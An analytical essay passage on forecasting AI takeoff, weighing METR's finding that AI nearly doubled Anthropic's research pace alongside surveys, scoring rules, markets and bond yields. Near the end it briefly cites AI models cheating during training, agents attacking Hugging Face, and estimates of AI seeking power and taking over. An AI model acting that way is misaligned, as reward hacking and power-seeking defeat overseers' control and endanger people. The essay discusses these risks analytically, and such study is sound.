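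A company's summary of its own evidence can leave out useful detail, as an earlier case shows. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version, which put the central estimate of the speedup factor just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

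The distinction matters because the company's safety policy sets thresholds for the acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the main assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company also seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

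Anthropic has reasons to prefer either a high or a low figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may like rapid progress. A high figure also brings Anthropic closer to its own safety thresholds and supports its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy. The report would be most useful if it included figures for R&D compute, which could show whether Tadepalli's estimate is right.

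### Evidence of a smaller effect

Other evidence suggests that AI contributes less than METR's headline figure implies. If Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are right that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, rapid progress may come mainly from companies spending more, even as each researcher and chip achieves less. AI may still be contributing, but rapid progress alone would be poor evidence that it is.

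Ramez Naam uses records of AI performance on real tasks inside companies. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 16 minutes, and Google's as showing the same for roughly 9-minute tasks. On METR's test tasks, the longest 80% time horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times the Google one. The records cover different models and different kinds of work, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, real tasks often depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, while a benchmark supplies everything the AI needs.

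Real-task data have their own selection problem, because as AI improves, people stop recording easy requests as separate tasks and hand over harder ones. The success rate can therefore stay low even while the AI gets much better. METR's tests avoid this by giving every system the same tasks.

A short horizon on real work also doesn't rule out a large speed-up. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a task that would take her 16 minutes. She spends 3 minutes explaining it and checking the result, and one time in five she has to do it herself. On average the task takes her 3 + 0.2 × 16, or 6.2 minutes, so she does such tasks 2.6 times as fast. On the same assumptions, she would do a 9-minute task about 1.9 times as fast. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far, as one would expect if Naam's figures are roughly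 right. Those figures are better evidence against the claim that AI could soon run the research alone than against a large speed-up.

Anthropic's own finding in September was more cautious than METR's in November. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, though thezvi notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two results are closer than they sound, because a speed-up of 1.7 or 1.9 times would be less than a doubling but still within METR's range. A company can also double its pace for a few months without sustaining it, and METR could include newer models.

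### What a twofold speed-up would imply

If AI has doubled the pace of software progress, the consequences depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find and whether AI's help keeps growing.

If AI's help stayed at its present level, the acceleration would fade for any value of the returns parameter r, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling each year, AI then doubled that pace, and staff and chips kept growing as before. If β, the exponent for how much harder improvements become, is 1, progress would slow from twice the old pace to 1.2 times within a year. If β is 0.32, which fits *GATE*'s estimate, it would slow to about 1.5 times the old pace over the same period.

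A pace that stays at 2 therefore requires AI's contribution to keep growing, but it doesn't require a takeoff. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if the feedback loop is half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, progress eventually settles at exactly twice its pace without feedback. A company could then improve its AI twice as fast for years, and return to roughly the old pace if AI stopped helping.

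If AI takes over the research completely, r would determine whether progress keeps accelerating from a pace of 2 (r above 1) or slows down (r below 1). Both cases start at the same pace, so a measurement of 2 in October 2026 cannot show whether r is above or below 1.

A second measurement could narrow this down. If METR or another evaluator repeated the study at Anthropic in October 2027 and found a pace of 1.2 to 1.5, AI's help had probably stopped growing, or was growing too slowly to offset the rising difficulty. A pace of 3 or 4 would suggest the loop was getting stronger, unless Anthropic had also expanded its R&D compute much faster than before. The evaluator would need the same index, the same rules for dating models, and permission to publish the figures on staff and chips.

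Outsiders can make some measurements from public records, without a company's permission. In 2026 METR researchers examined records of discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms for signs that AI had made such discoveries more frequent. They also classified the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check these records. But most contestants have far fewer chips than an AI company and no access to its unreleased models, so the public data could miss a speed-up that had already begun inside a company.

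## Judging forecasts that will not resolve in time

METR could measure how much AI sped up research at Anthropic because the company was already using it. Nobody can yet make a similar measurement to test forecasts of AGI in 2050 or human extinction by 2100. But people can already check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether other forecasters agree with her, and whether investors behave as if she were right.

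### Probabilities that have to fit together

A set of probabilities is **coherent** if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. Her forecasts are incoherent because if AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. The next table compares her total Brier score on the two questions with the total for answering 35% to both.

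| AGI arrives | 40% and 30% | 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Between 2036 and 2040 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Later or never | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The second pair of answers scores better whatever happens, so we don't have to wait until 2040 to know that her forecasts need correcting. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible case.

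Conflicts between conditional and unconditional forecasts are harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. She also gives a 50% chance that AI will double the pace of research across the industry by the end of 2028. If it does, she thinks AGI by 2035 is 70% likely, and if it doesn't, 20%. These numbers imply a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% chance of AGI by 2035, which is inconsistent with her 30% forecast by 15 percentage points.

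An opponent could turn those 15 points into a certain profit. By her own numbers, she should be willing to sell him a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035. She should also be willing to buy two tickets from him, one for 35 cents that pays a dollar if research doubles and AGI arrives by then, and one for 10 cents that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then without the doubling. He collects 45 cents and spends 30. He keeps the 15-cent difference whether or not AGI arrives by 2035, because if it does, they owe each other a dollar, and if it doesn't, none of the tickets pay.

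The check doesn't show which number is wrong. She could raise her 30% to 45%, lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 20%, or lower the 70% to 40%. She can't fix the problem by changing only the 20%, because it would have to become minus 10%. The first change makes AGI more likely, the second makes the doubling less likely, and the third makes the doubling less important.

Two forecasts can seem to conflict only because they assume different conditions. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* used asteroids as an example. If people would certainly deflect a large asteroid, the probability that one destroys humanity is close to zero, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to deflect it. Similarly, someone can coherently put the risk from AI at 1% with the safety work she expects and 10% without it. The commenter doubted that "without safety work"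 has a definite meaning for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

Coherence seems to go with accuracy to some extent. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues gave AI forecasters sets of logically related questions and measured how much an opponent could earn from their inconsistencies. The more consistent forecasters tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early warning of inaccuracy, but a forecaster can easily be coherent and wrong. One person can give AGI by 2030 a 99% chance and another 1%, and each can make all her other forecasts fit. A takeoff model that computes every date from one set of equations will normally be coherent whatever parameters the modeller chooses, so its coherence is little evidence that it is accurate.

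### The gap in the AI Impacts survey

The clearest apparent incoherence in AI forecasting comes from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Their even-odds date for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task, if not earlier.

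| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's account of the newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The 69-year gap does not show that any individual researcher held inconsistent views, because AI Impacts asked different people the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. The gap is far too large to be chance, so something about the questions must have caused it.

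The wording of the questions doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation of labour is a more demanding event because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs or tasks, such as serving on a jury, where being human is an advantage in itself. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, but then they were answering a different question from the one asked.

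The one real difference between the questions is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if respondents considered disruption very likely. The group asked about occupations gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. The group asked about tasks gave 50% by 2047, assuming no disruption. If both groups had the same event in mind, their answers imply at most a 30% chance (0.15/0.5) of avoiding disruption until 2047. Few AI researchers can have thought there was at least a 70% chance that a war or some other disaster would seriously disrupt science within 24 years.

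The order of the questions probably matters more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. This is a framing effect, but the later date may still be the better one, because thinking about hard cases can correct careless optimism.

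Grace and her co-authors also found a framing effect between questions about the same event. They asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. This framing effect can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because AI Impacts used both formats for both questions. But it does show that the respondents had no settled date in mind.

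As another check, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extrapolating that progress gave a median of 19 more years, close to the forecast of 24 years for all tasks and far from the forecast of 93 years for all occupations. The projection covers one area at a time, so the hardest areas could still take much longer.

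AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is better than quoting only the earlier date, as news reports often do, but it makes a contradiction between the answers to two questions look like ordinary uncertainty about one event. The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any of the dates, since both dates moved earlier in each round between 2022 and 2024.

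The survey's answers about an intelligence explosion are consistent, though they too can look contradictory. The typical respondent gave about even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. But the median probability of a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines surpassing humans at every task was 20%, rising to 80% within 30 years. A person can believe all of this if she thinks the acceleration will probably take between two and five years.

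Answers about extinction were steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey partly by arguing that the answers were coherent across four versions of the question, and that respondents put the risk over all time at least as high as the risk over 100 years. In the December 2024 round, the average was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for three versions combined. These versions all asked for a percentage, though, so their answers could be consistent because they share the same error. The "1 in X" experiment with the public showed how much a different format can change the answers.

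### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A forecaster has little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will score in her lifetime. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed **reciprocal scoring** as a solution. The organiser puts skilled forecasters into separate groups that cannot communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. If the other group is also trying to predict her group's median, the truth is the obvious target for everyone, so she studies the evidence because she expects them to study it too.

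Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have validated the method in some real-world settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, and that it did as well as ordinary scoring there. But they point out that its inventors' defence of it assumes that forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way of predicting the other group's forecasts. Forecasters of Covid policies could study infection data and the results of earlier policies, but forecasters of extinction by AI have nothing similar to study.

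The second assumption may fail once a tournament publishes its results. In game theory, a **focal point** is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal incentives, have become focal points for later tournaments. Suppose a forecaster concludes that the risk is 8%, but expects the other group to say 3% because the last tournament's experts did. If the penalty is the squared difference in percentage points, she expects to lose 25 points by answering 8% and none by answering 3%. If everyone reasons this way, both groups answer 3% and get perfect scores, whatever any of them believes. The range of forecasts may also narrow from one tournament to the next, which can look like progress towards the truth.

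AI systems are an extreme example of agreement without independent evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 human AI researchers. Most of these models would do very well under reciprocal scoring. But Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect what people have written, including published polls. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

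Models released after early March 2026 agreed even more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. If more effort doesn't change the answer, the first assumption behind reciprocal scoring has little support, at least for these models. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, so the answers are not pure repetition, but the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

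### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. The psychologist Drazen Prelec designed a method in 2004, the **Bayesian truth serum**, that can reward her for stating it. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

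The average here is a geometric mean. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares, so respondents have a reason to report those honestly too.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose AI researchers answer yes or no when asked whether AI will take over all AI research by 2030. Those who think it will happen expect 35% of their colleagues to say yes, and those who doubt it expect 15%. The table shows the score each kind of researcher should expect from each answer if everyone else answers honestly.

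| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A believer | +0.55 | −0.17 |
| A doubter | −0.13 | +0.04 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even though the believer thinks she is in the minority. Prelec proved that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, provided the group is large and its members would draw the same conclusions from the same information.

Some evidence suggests that the method also works on real people. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec told some of them that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used a related rule to find correct answers. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many Americans wrongly believe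 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so "Harrisburg" is more popular than people predict. Across several kinds of questions with known answers, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

A mistaken minority can produce the same pattern. Suppose 15% of researchers accept a bad argument for takeoff by 2028. They know that most colleagues reject it, so they predict that 20% will say yes. The other 85% have barely heard the argument and predict 5%. The average prediction is about 7%, so "yes" is about twice as popular as expected and the method selects it. When everyone shares an error and knows it, the predicted and actual shares are both 100%, the score is zero, and the result gives nobody a reason to reconsider. The method can reveal what forecasters really think about takeoff, which is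 useful if they are hiding it from employers or colleagues, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Traders in an ordinary prediction market rarely want to lock up money for decades, and nobody could collect winnings after human extinction. In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a **self-resolving market**, which pays people according to a later forecast instead of the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organiser then treats the final forecast as the best available estimate of the truth, because the last person has seen all the others. Earlier participants are paid for moving the market towards that forecast, except the last few, who get a fixed payment.

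Suppose the market gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and a participant with new evidence moves it to 40%. If q is the final forecast, her payment is

q × ln(0.4/0.2) + (1 − q) × ln(0.6/0.8)

If the market closes at 50%, she gains 0.20. If later participants reject her evidence and the market closes at 10%, she loses 0.19. Since she doesn't know when the market will close, she does best by persuading well-informed people, as long as those people report honestly.

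Srinivasan and his co-authors proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under their assumptions. Experiments would have to show whether people behave this way with questions about AI. Other equilibria also exist. If everyone expects later participants to repeat the opening forecast of 20%, anyone who departs from it will lose money, and the market will close at 20% whatever its participants know. A well-known published median would make this more likely. Organisers could reduce this risk by mixing in questions that will resolve soon, without identifying them to participants, and by collecting private forecasts before showing the market price.

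### What interest rates imply

Bond investors already bet large amounts of money on the distant future. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that they would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, if they expected transformative AI soon. If AI is going to make people much richer, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If it is going to kill them, they have no reason to save at all. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. A standard equation for the first case is

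real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth rate of consumption

where ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, expecting growth to be 10 percentage points higher should raise the rate by 10 points.

Suppose an investor assigns a probability p to AI either killing her or making her so rich that the repayment hardly matters before her bond matures. The bond is then worth only about 1 − p times as much to her as it would be otherwise, so she needs an extra yearly return of about −ln(1 − p)/T to hold it for T years.

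| Probability before the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In 2025 the US government paid roughly 2% above inflation on 10-year bonds. If bond investors as a whole had seen a 50% chance of takeoff or extinction by 2035, the rate without AI would have had to be about minus 5%, which is hard to believe. They apparently did not expect either outcome within ten years. The evidence from longer bonds is less clear. The real rate on 30-year bonds rose from about 1.6% when Chow and his co-authors wrote to about 2.5% in 2025. If AI had caused the whole rise, it would correspond to about a 24% chance of takeoff or extinction. But government deficits and central bank policy also affect these rates, as does heavy borrowing to build data centres,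 which companies might do for AI that is profitable but not transformative.

In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct effect by tracking American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or gave less weight to extreme outcomes. The releases might have disappointed investors who expected more, but the result does not support the idea that investors were increasingly expecting takeoff.

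Critics of the test also question whether expecting a takeoff would raise interest rates. A worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, and so may someone who thinks that only people who own capital before a takeoff will share in the gains. Their extra saving would push rates down. If enough investors think this way, rates could be low even when belief in a takeoff is widespread, though belief in near-certain extinction should still raise them.

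Another objection is that the few people who expect a takeoff may be unable to move the price. Someone who bets against long-term bonds could lose money for years before being proved right, and her winnings would be of little use if AI had made everyone rich or killed them. Chow and his co-authors replied that she doesn't have to wait for AI, because she would profit as soon as other investors agreed with her. That is true, but she would then be betting on other investors' opinions, much like a participant in a self-resolving market.

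Low interest rates are therefore evidence that bond investors don't expect a takeoff soon. Their view deserves weight because they risk a lot of money, but most of them have no access to unreleased AI models or to the companies' research records. A forecaster who expects a takeoff by 2030 should be able to say what she knows that they don't. If she has only public charts that any bank could have studied, their disagreement should lower her confidence.

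## Combining the results into a degree of support

Low interest rates are some evidence against an early takeoff, and faster research at Anthropic is some evidence for one. To combine these results, a reader can list the rival models, estimate how probable each result was under each model, and multiply the likelihood ratios. Before multiplying, she has to allow for possible measurement errors and for results that come from the same data.

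### When the measurement may be wrong

Suppose a fast-takeoff model gives a 40% chance that research at a leading company will accelerate by a certain date, and a slow-takeoff model gives a 4% chance. An evaluator then reports an acceleration. If the report is certainly correct, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the fast-takeoff model.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the measurement is unsound, and that an unsound one would show an acceleration 30% of the time under either model. The probability of the evaluator's report is then

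fast model: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.37

slow model: 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.118

and the ratio is only about 3.1. The next table shows what this does to a reader who starts with even odds and to one who starts with odds of 1 to 9 for the fast model.

| Chance that the measurement is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
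| 10% | 5.9 | 86% | 40% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 76% | 26% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 67% | 19% |

Most of the slow model's 0.118 comes from the possibility of error, so even moderate doubt has a large effect. With 30% doubt, the ratio could not exceed 8.8 even if the probability of an acceleration were 100% under the fast model and 0% under the slow one. Checking the measurement can therefore be more useful than refining the models.

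The report of an acceleration should also change how much each reader trusts the measurement. The reader who started with even odds should now put the chance that it is unsound at 37%, and the reader who started at 1 to 9 should put it at 63%. This is reasonable, since a very surprising reading is often faulty, but it also gives a sceptic an easy way to dismiss any result. She can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make the measurement unsound and how she would find out.

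A 30% doubt about METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is not extreme. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark questions.

### More models and more results

Two models are too few here, because AI could double the pace of research and keep it there without causing a takeoff. The table below adds this possibility as a third model. The starting probabilities are invented, and the calculation again assumes a 30% chance that the measurement is unsound.

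| Model | Start | Chance of an acceleration, if measured soundly | After a reported acceleration | After slow growth on real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating loop: AI research keeps speeding up | 25% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
| Lasting boost: AI speeds up research, but the loop is too weak to sustain itself | 35% | 30% | 43% | 47% |
| Little effect: other causes explain most progress | 40% | 4% | 19% | 24% |

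The reported acceleration halves the probability of the "little effect" model, but much of the lost probability goes to the lasting boost model instead of the accelerating loop model.

The last column adds a result that points the other way. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's tests implied. The table uses assumed probabilities for such a result of 50% under the accelerating loop, 70% under the lasting boost and 80% under little effect. Multiplying these probabilities by the earlier ones is reasonable because Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

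Results from the same company need more care. Shortly before METR's study appeared, Anthropic told investors in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. The filing and the study both rely on Anthropic's records, so the same mistake could affect both. If a reader gave each a ratio of 3.1 and multiplied them as if they were independent, she would move from 10% to 52%. The filing is better used to adjust her trust in the study, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. If it lowers her doubt about the study from 30% to 20%, the study's ratio rises from 3.1 to 4.1 and she moves from 10% to 31%.

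Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues count these as independent methods and think the shared shift strengthens the signal. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same AI releases. Their agreement shows that the releases impressed many kinds of people, which is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

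### The revisions of November 2026

Within two weeks of METR's study, several well-known forecasters had announced earlier dates. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

A median in 2027 means at least a 50% chance of SAR by the end of that year. If Lifland had previously given this 25%, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 3. Starting from 20%, he needed a ratio of at least 4, and from 10%, at least 9. Someone with a median of 2030 could easily have given 20% or 25%, so his shift is about as large as METR's study could justify alone, or slightly larger. He and his colleagues say the study was the biggest influence but not the only one.

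Daniel Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so he had less updating to do. The measured speed-up was still a surprise. In August, Lifland and colleagues had reported that their timelines were slightly shorter and that better modelling made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they disclosed that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. That figure came from the model, and Kokotajlo himself may have allowed for the model being wrong.

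A low probability does not by itself show what to believe instead. Suppose a modeller starts with the odds of 1 to 9 from the earlier example. She is 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% probability, and puts the other 10% on some unknown model that would have given it 40%. If she fully trusts the measurement, she should now be 53% sure that her model was wrong. If she has a 30% doubt about the measurement, she should be 26% sure. The AI Futures team looked for what had gone wrong in its model but reached no strong conclusions.

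The team calculated its median of February 2027 using only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7. This assumes that the figure is correct and relies on a small set of unusual runs. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later because research in those runs was accelerating less steeply. The team's final judgement is that SAR will probably arrive sometime in 2027, which is sensibly more cautious than the February median.

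The team also lists five simpler methods, most of which give dates in 2027. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another uses the extra speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gives July or December. Both depend on how fast Anthropic has recently progressed, so they don't independently confirm METR's study. A third, a toy model by Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain a takeoff, which is the point in dispute.

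Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, called the study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than the overall figure suggests. She estimates that software progress alone is two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times.

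Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, 12. But METR had considered those estimates when it reached its conclusions, so the match is not an independent check. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough.

Paul Christiano, who had been less inclined than Yudkowsky to expect an abrupt takeoff, gave some of the most alarming forecasts. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said the risk was high within three years, and roughly even if companies build AI in the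 fastest and easiest way.

METR's study cannot support all of this. It concerns the pace of research, while a takeover also requires AI systems that seek power and can defeat the people trying to stop them. Christiano relies on other evidence for those requirements, including AI models that cheat during training and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Judging whether he changed his estimate too much would require knowing what probability he gave the same events before the summer.

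### Forecasters who moved less

Two people can reasonably respond differently to the same result if one of them had expected it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that he made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones, and that many of the November revisions were overdue. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 45% chance and is 80% sure that METR will find a doubled pace. If that finding would raise her forecast to 48%, its absence would lower it to 33%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must be 45%. The result she expects would therefore move her forecast by only 3 points.

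In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated his views strongly on when AI will automate AI research but only moderately on whether a takeoff will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

METR's study made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The effect of labour on total effort is harder to judge. A doubled pace without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would limit research only at several times today's pace. He raised his estimate of the last link a little, because factors other than AI also seem to have helped in late 2025.

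Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. Under either explanation, one link in the loop is stronger than expected. His response seems to fit the evidence best, since a study of today's pace can provide more evidence about how far away automation is than about what happens afterwards.

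Hyperdimensional reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity, were more sceptical of the study itself. The objections were that the public report fell short of rigorous evidence because of Anthropic's redactions, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities.

These objections affect different parts of the calculation. Redactions are a reason to raise the probability that the measurement is unsound. Spending on computing power could cause a real acceleration, so it raises the probability of one under the slow model. If that probability is 15% instead of 4%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.9, even with no extra doubt about the measurement.

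After Anthropic published its automation index but before METR's study appeared, Narayanan made a broader argument that automating tasks does not imply faster progress, and that faster progress does not imply a takeoff. For example, companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers, and he thinks it is unclear how much their users have gained. METR's study is evidence against him on whether progress has become faster, at least for tasks that a computer can grade, but it hardly affects his claim that people will remain a bottleneck.

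### Two years of changing dates

During 2025 these forecasters mostly moved their dates later. In 2026 they began moving them earlier, and the November revisions continued that shift. The table shows Kokotajlo's central estimates, which are directly comparable only when they are for the same milestone.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| When work on *AI 2027* began | AGI | 2027 |
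| Spring 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |

These changes came partly from new data and partly from new opinions about old data. In April, the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of newly tested models. He had also decided that full coding automation required AI to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every 4 months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change.

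A forecaster can move her timeline later and then earlier again without overreacting. If she starts at probability p and revises as she should, the squares of her changes will add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. Suppose her probability of SAR by the end of 2027 goes from 45% to 25%, then to 35% and finally to 60%. The squares add up to 0.11, well below p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 here. Ten swings between 25% and 60% would add up to about 1.2, which would be strong evidence that she was reacting to noise.

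### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single probability can hide how little a forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than one number. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The **Belief** that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because she knows of only one side with a star. The **Plausibility** is 4/6, because she has ruled out only two sides. If she assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

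An expert can describe her belief about an event with three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that it will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone, so a forecaster who gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for takeoff and one who gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would both assign it a 50% chance. But the second forecaster thinks most of the relevant evidence is still missing.

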